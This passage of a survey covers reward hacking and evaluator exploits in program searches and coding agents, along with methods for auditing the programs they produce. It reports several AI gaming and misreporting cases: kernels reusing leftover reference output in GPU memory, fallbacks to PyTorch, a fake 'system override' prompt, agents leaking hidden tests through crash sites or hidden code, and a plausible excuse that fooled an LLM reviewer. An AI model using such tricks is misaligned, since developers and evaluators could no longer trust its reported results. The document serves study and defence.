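Later systems use language models to write patches, and their passing patches are correct much more often. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied three such tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python projects. The tools appeared to solve between 53.0% and 62.2% of the problems. But the benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when fixing each problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

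A program called PatchDiff then searched for errors that even the full tests missed. It prompts a language model to write tests that pass with the human patch and fail with the automatic one, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude tests with random results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches with such differences by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were right, but could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a mathematics library, which rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when they had none. This happened only when automatic evaluation was off. The human developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. Like the libtiff patches, the automatic patch removed a false error by disabling the check that raised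 it. It skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by a little over six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same method would give about 31%. By comparison, about 95% of GenProg's plausible patches were wrong, although the two studies used different bugs and programming languages.

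Programmers are still cautious about such patches. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked software reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that only added tests, 79.5% were likely to accept a human's work and 61.5% an AI system's. The gap was clearer for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, with 146 respondents rating the AI version lower and 21 rating it higher. These are opinions and do not establish that the AI-written changes were worse.

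Neither Smith's team nor Wang's set out to change the environment, so their studies could count a patch as correct if it was right on every input but depended on one environment. Their figures mostly measure wrong answers on other inputs. The 304 GenProg patches that failed when Qi and colleagues improved the checks are a closer measure of dependence on the evaluator.

### What made researchers suspicious

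In the known cases, researchers usually found the problem because a result did not match their expectations. Three cases in the table, from Lehman and colleagues, also fit this pattern.

| What looked odd | Case | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Program too small | Multiplexer rules | The engine's order of evaluation supplied conditions |
| Program too small | Food-choosing networks | Food and poison alternated |
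| Sudden jump in scores | GenProg | A candidate had deleted the target files |
| Sudden jump in scores | Jumping creatures | They somersaulted without jumping |
| Sudden jump in scores | Q\*bert player | A bug in the game gave out endless points |
| Near-perfect results too early | Aircraft brake | The simulator recorded huge forces as zero |
| Search slower than before | Robot arm | The main motor did not work |

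Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers. He then scored them instead by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures scored almost ten times better than before. He watched them and saw that they kicked off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot of the tower high into the air.

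The Q\*bert player came from a team at the University of Freiburg. After the player finished the first level of the Atari game in a particular way, the game did not move on to the next level, and the platforms blinked while the score kept rising. The bug raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game had not known about it.

A search can also go suspiciously badly. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a robot arm to a target, and after a change to the simulator the search took five times as long. The change had disabled the motor that turned the arm towards distant targets. The networks still turned the whole robot by whipping its elbow round.

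Small size is hard to use as a test, because someone has to know how small a correct program can be. *A Survey on The Multiplexer (MUX)* (Dang, 2025) gives a proven lower bound for multiplexer circuits of 2*N* − 2 gates for *N* data bits, counting only AND and OR gates. That is 14 gates for the 11-input version. A circuit built from the published evolved rules without their order of precedence would need about 20 gates. It would give wrong answers, but its size would be well above the bound, so the bound would not have revealed the problem.

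Correct programs can also be short. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) notes that patches from AI agents are typically smaller and more localized than human fixes, especially when the problem is simple. A sudden jump in scores may be a real discovery. A short program or a sudden jump is a reason to look more closely, and in the multiplexer's case the answers turned out to be correct.

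The evidence is also biased, because Lehman and colleagues collected only surprises, which excludes any dependence that nobody noticed. Thompson's circuit shows how easily a dependence might go unnoticed. The circuit improved gradually, and nobody could have told from its final score that it depended on one patch of silicon.

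## Do program searches driven by language models do the same?

GenProg and EC-Star made new candidates by changing programs at random. Many newer systems have a language model write the changes instead, but the rest of the cycle is much the same. The score still depends on both the program and its evaluator, so these newer searches can reward the same dependences and exploits as the older ones.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to search for programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies an evaluator and a few simple starting programs. In each round, the system gives the model some of the better programs found so far to modify, and the evaluator runs and scores the results. In most of these experiments, the evolved programs were search procedures.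 Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object, and its score was that of the best one it found.

### How a language model differs from blind mutation

Georgiev and colleagues say that the model's changes follow the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice, rather than being random character flips. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from the model, whereas EC-Star's largest search reportedly went through 40 trillion candidates, although on a very different task.

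Using a language model also widens the range of possible exploits. GenProg mostly rearranged or removed code that the program already contained, so many of its bad patches were deletions. A language model can write code that appears nowhere in the parent program. Its training data include a lot of test code, so it can also draw on the usual ways of writing tests and getting past them.

*Kevin* (2025) reports exploits of this kind from a project that trained models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Each kernel was supposed to replace an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In early experiments, a small model often used the PyTorch version, known as the reference, instead of writing a working kernel. It did so in ways that random edits would rarely produce. Sometimes it copied the reference outright, and sometimes it defined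 its answer as a subclass of the reference, which inherits the reference's working method. It also used "try" and "except" statements, which can run the reference whenever the new kernel fails.

Kevin's developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself after each reward, so these kernels did not come from an evolving population. Their explanation would also apply to an evolutionary search. When a model cannot write correct kernels, the fake ones are probably the only ones that earn any reward. The developers switched to a more capable model, but it still tended to rewrite only the simple operations and leave those that take more computation in PyTorch.

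### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate PyTorch operations into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, and then evolved the kernels to run faster. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some of them were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch.

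A kernel's speed was supposed to count only if its output matched the reference output. Some kernels passed this check without doing the calculation, because the right answer was already in memory.

A kernel writes its result into a block of GPU memory called the output buffer. Programs often reserve this block without clearing it, since the kernel should overwrite everything in it. PyTorch also keeps blocks that a program has released and reuses them, which is faster than requesting new memory from the GPU. If the evaluator runs the reference first and then releases a block that still holds a copy of the answer, the candidate may receive that block as its output buffer. It can then pass in almost no time without writing anything.

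This exploit works only if the reference runs before the candidate. If the candidate ran first, it would have no answer to reuse, and the check would compare whatever happened to be in memory with the correct result. The published multiplexer rules also gave right answers only because of an order that the evaluator supplied, but those rules did part of the computation, whereas in Sakana's case the reference did all of it.

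According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a news report, a user of the social network X soon measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that the company had run its benchmark twice and got inconsistent results, which should have been a warning.

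In a reply dated 22 February in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana thanked readers "like @main_horse" for testing the kernels and identifying the problem. The company said that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". It described "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) also reports. Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

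The exploit may not have been a deliberate discovery, though this wording makes it sound like one. A kernel that wrote nothing because of an ordinary bug would have been very fast, and if it passed the check, the search would have kept it.

Sakana apologised, said it had strengthened its evaluation code and promised to revise its claims, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*. Its chief executive, David Ha, then told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested a much smaller gain, "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as PyTorch, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

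Later that year, a Sakana team published fuller figures in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with design faults. Their lists of such tasks contain 88 of the 200.

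They print two kernels that they regard as cheating, but neither relies on leftover memory. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal. The reference does this inefficiently, while the kernel multiplies each row by a single number. That method is sound, and its measured speed-up of 51 times is due more to the slow reference than to the kernel.

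The other kernel scored a speedup of 124 times on a task that applies a long series of operations to its input. One of the last is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. By then each list contains only one number, so softmax returns 1 whatever the input. The final output is therefore always about 0.76 times a fixed scaling factor, and the kernel writes that value directly. Its code still includes the earlier calculations but never uses their result, so a compiler can leave them out. The kernel gives correct output for a badly designed task, but nobody could use it to carry out the operations the task was meant to test.

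Some of the team's other kernels also depended on how the evaluator ran them, though less dramatically. Lange and colleagues evolved each kernel for speed on one input size and then tested it on other sizes. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex one kept it.

Researchers who use Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels still have to screen it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If a review found that the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers moved on to the next fastest.

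Kernels that leave most of their output unwritten have continued to pass evaluation. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested kernels from five model configurations. One kernel had a recorded speed-up of 283 times, although it wrote only 0.3% of its output buffer. The rest of the buffer presumably held acceptable values already. For the best model, Agarwal and colleagues independently verified speed-ups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median of 1.235 times.

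### Weak verifiers in mathematics

Even when a mathematical problem has exact requirements, the evaluator often checks them only approximately. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions.

One cause was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at points a distance *h* apart, starting from zero. This function passes:

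*f*(*x*) = cos(2π*x* / *h*)

It equals 1 at every point the evaluator checks and −1 halfway between them. (The example is constructed, but it shows the kind of gap that Georgiev and colleagues describe.)

Numerical tolerance caused similar trouble. Computers usually store decimals approximately, so an evaluator may treat two lengths as equal if they differ by a tiny amount. The team's first evaluator did this when checking for polygons in which every corner was the same distance from four others. The search placed many of the corners in almost the same spot. Any corner outside that cluster is almost the same distance from all the corners inside it, so the evaluator accepted the polygons.

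The team was more careful with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checked the sofa only at a series of positions would miss any cutting through the wall between those positions. The team gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, and AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best solution, the Gerver sofa.

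Another exploit depended on knowledge that only a language model would bring to the search. Some evolved programs could question cheaper language models, which played characters in a logic puzzle and did not always have to tell the truth. One program got a perfect score by starting its question with a fake "system override" that ordered the character to be truthful, a trick people also use to get chatbots to ignore their instructions.

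Another AlphaEvolve project produced functions with a hidden dependence like those of the step-counting organism and the food-choosing networks. Algebraic geometers repair sharp points and crossings in shapes with an operation called a blow-up, which they may have to repeat many times. One way to prove that the process ends is to find a ranking function, a measure of complexity that goes down at every step and cannot go down forever. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that in the first few runs, some evolved functions used information that accidentally revealed how far the process had gone. For example, the state included the number of "exceptional divisors", the pieces that blow-ups add. A function can use that count as a clock and go down at every step without measuring any progress. The researchers removed this option for the published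 experiments.

### A policy that threw nothing away

Some exploits look like simple programming mistakes. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a KV cache. An eviction policy saves memory by keeping only some of these results. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for better policies.

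Two evolved policies were supposed to keep only the *k* most useful pieces, but they kept everything. Both used a standard function that moves the top *k* items to the end of a list, but neither then removed the other items. The evaluator never checked the list's length, so it tested these policies with a full cache. They lost no information, which gave them an unfair advantage over any policy that stays within the limit.

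People and models can easily forget to cut a list. In ordinary programming, this mistake would probably show up as a bug, but here it raised the score. The researchers found it by checking which pieces the policies had kept. They discarded the high score from iteration 1,264 of one run and instead reported the program from iteration 1,073.

They had also misjudged the search system. The selection code was outside the section of the starting program that they had marked for evolution, with a comment that the markers protected it. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied the model's edits.

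### How often it happens

Researchers have begun to measure how often model-driven searches improve a score without improving the program. The highest rates come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of attempts by three language models in five agent configurations. An agent here is a model that can run code and revise its work over many steps. The agents saw their results on one set of tests, and the researchers checked the programs on a second, hidden set. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score with no gain on the hidden tests. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design, the figure was 46.8%.

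The share of results with this pattern grew as the agents kept optimising, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Selection on a fixed evaluator would be expected to produce this increase. But the measure counts ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks, so it does not show that agents attacked the evaluator in most of these cases.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison on 30 larger projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked combinations of features that the written specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test might need both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

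Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, still had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under each of the three search strategies tested. One kept several branches and expanded the most promising program, another refined a single program step by step, and the third did the same but remembered the best version. No strategy was consistently safest. Longer searches did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

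Some of the failures were blatant, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers. But a gap can also arise without gaming, when a programmer builds each feature correctly but fails to connect them. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps among weaker models, which could reflect poor programming as much as gaming. The worst gaps also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

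Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which agents ran their own experiments between official evaluations. An audit of 90 runs found none in which an agent had read the evaluator or the hidden test cases. In two runs, however, agents used failed evaluations to extract hidden information. The system reported where a program had crashed, so a program could, for example, crash on one line if a hidden value was high and on another if it was low. The best programs also did well on new test cases, which suggests their improvements were mostly real.

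| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, kernels | visible gain without a hidden gain | 73.8% of optimisations |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, algorithms | visible gain without a hidden gain | 46.8% of optimisations |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Code | visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | 43 to 48 points |
| Peng and colleagues | reading the evaluator or hidden cases | 0 of 90 runs |
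| Peng and colleagues | getting values out through failed evaluations | 2 of 90 runs |

These figures can't be averaged into one rate because the tasks and definitions differ too much. Another benchmark, *KernelGenBench* (2026), reports only the number of shortcuts that its automatic checks caught, which was 13 when models had one attempt at each problem and 30 when they had five. The checks may have missed some shortcuts.

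Access to the evaluator probably explains part of the variation. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Where Autonomy Belongs* that several current systems tell their models or agents to read the evaluator's source code, which makes it easier to fit programs to its fixed test cases. One program from a search with this access scored 0.809 on the official tests and 0.688 on a different kind of input. Ai, Liu and colleagues list CORAL among the systems that give such access, but Peng and colleagues describe its grader as hidden. Both accounts could be right if CORAL's agents could see some of the scoring code but not the part that decided the official score.

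More capable systems sometimes game their tests less. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and selected versions by a numerical grade. Later versions gamed kernel tasks less often than earlier ones, although the grade did not measure gaming and the selection tests included no kernel tasks. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the improvement. Together with the gaps that Zhao and colleagues found, this suggests that some gaming comes from a lack of skill and fades when a system can solve the task properly.

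### How the counting changes the result

Skilled models still cheat, however. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The agent was working on software tasks, not evolving programs, but the runs show how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat exploits.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half of the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

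| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it did not do. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

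Suppose a program search produces ten kernels, of which six are truly 1.2 times as fast as the reference and four have a fake speed-up of 50 times. The average is 20.7 times if the researchers count the fakes, 1.2 if they leave them out, and 1.12 if they count each fake as no improvement. Lange and colleagues excluded whole tasks, so the drop they report from 3.13 to 1.49 also depends on which tasks they judged to be faulty. The median in the example is 1.2 under all three methods, but it would differ between them if most of the kernels were fake.

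## How can a finished program be audited?

Researchers must detect a faked speed-up before they can decide how to count it. An auditor looking for hidden dependencies in a finished program can read it, alter it or run it under different conditions. Reading requires the fewest resources, only the program's text and a description of the engine that runs it, so it makes sense to start there.

### Writing out the implicit conditions

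When a rule set applies only the first rule that matches, the auditor adds the negation of every earlier rule's conditions to each rule and simplifies the result. A reader can then judge each rule on its own.

In the published EC-Star solution, the rule for data bit 3 has only the condition "bit 2 is 0". Written out in full, the rule becomes "if the address is 011, choose data bit 3".

If the added conditions contradict a rule's own, the rule never determines the output. Checking for such contradictions would expose the three idle rules in EVOTER's blood-pressure list. The work grows quickly, though, because a list of *n* rules needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 negations, or 136 for the 17 entries in this list.

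The auditor should then run the original and the rewritten rules in the original engine and compare their outputs. A mismatch may mean that the auditor has misunderstood how the engine chooses between rules. This is an easy mistake to make because EVOTER's method of choosing varies with the task, and Shahrzad and colleagues note that in some tasks the engine may carry out the actions of all the rules that apply. The same printed rules therefore have different implicit conditions in different tasks.

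An auditor who rewrites a program's rules can find only the ways the program depends on how the engine chooses between them, and must know how the engine makes that choice. The 2013 description of EC-Star would not have been enough, because it did not specify how the engine chooses.

### Changing the evaluator and keeping the inputs

An auditor can also change one feature of the evaluator, run the program on the same inputs and see whether any output changes. For a first-match list, the auditor can shuffle the rules.

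Two rules conflict if they give different outputs and some input meets the conditions of both. If no two rules conflict, their order cannot matter. If two do conflict, moving one or the other to the front changes the answer on the inputs they share.

The six-entry list for the 6-input multiplexer has four conflicts among its five conditional rules, all involving rule 3 ("if a1 is 1, output 1").

| Conflicting rules | Where the order matters | Right answer | Order needed |
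|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | address 11, d3 is 0 | 0 | 1 before 3 |
| 2 and 3 | address 10, d2 is 0 | 0 | 2 before 3 |
| 3 and 4 | address 11, d3 is 1, d1 is 0 | 1 | 3 before 4 |
| 3 and 5 | address 10, d2 is 1, d0 is 0 | 1 | 3 before 5 |

Rules 1 and 2 must therefore come before rule 3, and rules 4 and 5 after it. The order within each pair doesn't matter, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 correct orders. With the default rule kept last, the other five rules have 5! = 120 possible orders, so only one order in 30 is right on all 64 inputs.

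The average score over all 120 orders is also easy to work out. When a1 is 0, at most one conditional rule applies, so the program always answers those 32 inputs correctly. The 16 inputs with address 11 fall into four equal groups.

| d3 | d1 | Rules that apply | Right answer | Share of orders that give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 3 and 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
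| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, for example, two of the three rules output 0, so the answer is right unless rule 3 comes first. The average of the last column is 2/3. Address 10 gives the same result with rules 2, 3 and 5. The overall average is therefore (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6, or about 53 correct answers out of 64.

Counting the orders by score shows how much a single shuffle can reveal.

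| Correct answers out of 64 | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 48 | 40 |
| 52 | 20 |
| 56 | 44 |
| 60 | 12 |
| 64 | 4 |

Trying rule 3 first gives the lowest possible score, 48 out of 64, because the list then outputs 1 whenever a1 is 1, which is correct for only half of those 32 inputs. If the auditor runs all 64 inputs, randomly shuffling the rules has a 29-in-30 chance of revealing that the result depends on rule order. The chance is lower with only a few inputs, because some orders give wrong answers on just four of the 64.

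The eight stand-alone rules pass this test, giving 64 correct answers in each of the 40,320 possible orders. Each rule specifies an address and the value of the selected bit, so exactly one rule applies to each input.

An auditor has to change something that the engine uses. For the published 11-input solution, that would be how the engine breaks ties, not the order of the printed rules.

The same approach works for other parts of an evaluator. Ellefsen's team could have exposed their food-choosing networks by presenting the same objects in a different order, and Sims could have exposed his twitching swimmers by shortening the simulator's time steps. But each of these tests requires the auditor to suspect the right feature.

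### Running the program somewhere else

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular feature can change many at once by running the program in a fresh process, on a second implementation of its language, or on different hardware. Comparing outputs is better than comparing scores, because a changed evaluator may give the same score for different reasons.

Software engineers have studied a closely related problem in test suites, the collections of automatic checks that developers run after changing a program. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, explain that tests should give the same results in any order, and that methods for choosing which tests to run first generally assume they do. But some tests rely on files or values in memory that an earlier test left behind. Zhang and colleagues found such tests in every suite they examined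 from four real programs, whether people or software had written it. They also tried five methods of reordering tests, and each produced suites that failed although the original order had passed.

Testers call a test "brittle" if it passes only after another test, the "state-setter", has set up the state it needs. A "victim" is a test that fails because an earlier test, the "polluter", has left something behind. By analogy, GenProg's broken candidates were brittle, and the candidate that deleted the target files was their state-setter. In Sakana's memory exploit, the reference calculation was the state-setter because it left the right answer in memory.

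Order dependence is common in some languages. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, 2021) analysed 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects and found 7,571 flaky ones, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Test order caused 59% of these, and problems with the testing infrastructure caused another 28%. Most of the rest came from network access and random numbers.

An audit has to separate the effects of order from those of chance. The auditor first repeats the runs in their original order. Any result that changes must have changed for some reason other than order, such as random numbers. The auditor then repeats the runs in reversed or shuffled order. Gruber estimates that it takes 170 reruns on average to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky, which is more than many studies have done. But repeating the runs in the original order would never expose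 a test that depends only on order, because the test would pass every time.

Running tests one after another doesn't prevent order dependence either. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) reports order-dependent tests in Jest, a popular testing tool, even though Jest runs them in sequence. The tests could still share files or other state.

A fresh process clears the program's memory but not files on disk or data on a server, so the auditor has to restore those too. A fresh process can also hide a fault that appears only when a program runs more than once. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) started a fresh process for each GPU kernel it audited and then called the kernel repeatedly. One kernel gave the right output on the first call and wrong outputs on the second and third.

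Moving programs to another software version can change the results of an audit. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter checks to kernels that had already passed an evaluation, and 62.1% failed. When it re-audited a sample of 245 kernels on an older version of PyTorch, using the same model of GPU, 68.6% failed. The sample's margin of error is about six points either way, so the difference is only just larger than chance would explain. The two percentages also don't show which kernels failed on one version and passed on the other, which an auditor would want to know.

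When a program gives different outputs in two environments, the auditor still has to find out why. Execution traces, which Krawiec and colleagues use to guide a search, could help. The auditor can record every intermediate result in both environments and look for the cause where the two traces first differ.

A second implementation may share the feature a program depends on, and then running the program there won't expose the dependence. For example, the published multiplexer rules would run perfectly on a second engine that also gave precedence to lower-numbered outputs. Testing on different hardware matters most for programs like Thompson's circuit, which did worse on a second chip of the same model.

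### Removing parts of the program

A knock-out test disables one part of a program and measures what changes. It can identify which parts affect the program's behavior, as it did when Thompson clamped cells in his circuit.

The total score may reveal little about how a program's rules work. Removing any one of the five conditional rules from the six-entry multiplexer list lowers its score from 64 to 56. Removing any one of the eight stand-alone rules also lowers the score to 56, but in that case the program gives no answer on eight inputs. The list still answers every input after losing a conditional rule, but it gets eight wrong because a later rule answers them instead. The missing rule had been preventing later rules from answering those inputs.

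Testing parts one at a time can miss those that matter only when their backups are also removed. The published EC-Star rule for address 100 contains two copies of "bit 1 is 0". Deleting either copy changes nothing, but deleting both makes the program select the wrong data bit for address 110, because the shortened rule then also applies to that address and takes precedence over the rule for data bit 6. An auditor therefore has to remove parts in groups as well as one at a time.

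Li and colleagues used a kind of knock-out test to find kernels that leave their main calculation to an existing library. They recorded which library routines ran, picked those that did a large share of the computation, and replaced their results with random numbers of a similar size and spread. If the kernel's final output changed by more than one part in a thousand, it depended on those routines. Unlike a comparison of outputs, this test works even when the kernel's output is perfect.

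Two tests for undeclared library use, one of which looks for direct calls to Nvidia's libraries, together caught 52 of 60 kernels written to use those libraries. On 114 other records that human reviewers had labelled, from a partly overlapping collection, the tests caught 29 of the 34 kernels with undeclared library use and raised false alarms on 14 of the other 80. A simpler screen, which measured the share of running time spent in a kernel's own code, caught 33 of the 34 but raised 48 false alarms.

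The full audit also included stress tests of the outputs. Six existing checkers had accepted kernels from two main collections, one of them Sakana's. Of the accepted kernels that the audit could decide, it rejected between 56.1% and 70.8%. Human reviews gave lower estimates, from 44.2% to 51.6%, partly because the reviewers, unlike the audit, allowed openly declared library use. Li and colleagues also applied their own ban on using libraries for the main calculation, which the original instructions had not always included.

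Automatic simplification repeats the knock-out test many times. It deletes pieces of a program, keeps each deletion that leaves the outputs unchanged, and stops when it finds nothing more to remove. The shorter program is easier to read and may also work better on new inputs. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), 79.9% of the programs that passed their training cases also passed every new case, averaged over 18 problems. The figure was 84.3% after simplification and 100% for runs that reached the smallest known size, although a search may not reach that size in the time available. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) also describes simplifying evolved programs before testing them on new cases, to improve their results on those cases. However, Smith's team found that shortening GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting.

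However, simplification can increase a program's hidden dependence on its engine. Suppose an auditor simplifies the eight fully specified rules for the 11-input multiplexer and checks the outputs only in EC-Star's engine. The simplifier can delete all 12 conditions that require a 1, because the engine's precedence makes them unnecessary. The original program works in any engine, but the simplified one depends heavily on EC-Star's, even though the program gets a perfect score at every check. An auditor can prevent this by checking each deletion in at least two engines that choose between rules differently.

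### Proving that the program is correct

A proof can cover every input, including those nobody has time to test. The 70-input multiplexer has 2^70 possible input combinations, or about a billion trillion. But if a rule set names data bits and tests only the six address bits, an auditor can prove it correct by checking 64 addresses.

Every such proof makes an assumption about the evaluator. For the published 11-input rules, the theorem is that they choose the right data bit on every input if the engine gives precedence to lower-numbered outputs. The theorem for the fully specified rules assumes only that the engine chooses one of the rules that apply. Writing down the assumption is a large part of the benefit, because it makes a hidden dependence explicit.

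For more complicated programs, the proof tool needs a model of the machine. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to help prove that GPU kernels are safe, meaning that they do not misuse memory or let parallel threads interfere with each other. An earlier system, ProofWright, verified 74% of 100 relatively simple kernels but none of a larger collection of 1,370 that included heavily optimised ones. *KernelArmor* extends the model of Nvidia's CUDA platform to cover more of what optimised kernels do. It also checks that the language model has only added notes for the proof tool and has not changed the program, since a proof about an altered program would not show that the original is safe. These proofs cover only safety, so a verified kernel can still calculate the wrong answer.

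Formal proof is impractical for features that have no usable model. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a search for fast GPU kernels, found no tool that modelled the asynchronous operations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in which calculations continue while the program does other things. The best candidate covered about 16% of the project's problems, so the team ruled out formal proof before starting. Instead, they repeatedly tested the exact file they were about to submit, using many random seeds. This did not protect them from a fault in their own scorer, which for a time accepted evaluations that had run too few of the required tests.

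### Tracing the ancestry

If the search saved each candidate's parents and scores, an auditor can trace the finished program back to the step where its score jumped. The auditor can then run the parent and child from that step in both the original evaluator and a changed one to see what the new code gained. If the child outperforms its parent only in the original evaluator, this suggests a hidden dependence or an exploit. Grabowski's team used a similar method to find that one inserted instruction was responsible for their step-counting organism's success on right-turn paths.

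A jump in score with no relevant change in the program is even more informative. Running one of GenProg's broken candidates before and after the target files were deleted would have shown that something outside its code caused its perfect score.

But a program can also come to depend on rule precedence without any jump in its score. Suppose a mutation removes "bit 0 is 1" from the fully specified rule for data bit 1. The program still scores 2,048 out of 2,048 in EC-Star's engine. With the precedence reversed, it scores only 1,920, because the rule now also decides address 000 and picks the wrong bit there. An auditor can find this drop by replaying the whole line of ancestors in a second engine, but not from the original scores alone.

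### Asking a language model to review the code

Reading a program takes time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Most of these studies concern cheating on tests, a narrower problem than hidden dependence.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3, so any program that passed must have broken the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then reviewed records of agents that had passed. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-file problems. On larger projects with many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

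Some agents escaped detection by giving a plausible excuse. One was supposed to replace outdated setting names but gave the old names priority over the new ones, as the faulty test required, and called this backward compatibility. The reviewing model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues also had the models review ordinary tasks. Most of the flagged records they examined there turned out to be real cheating, so the flag rate on those tasks is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

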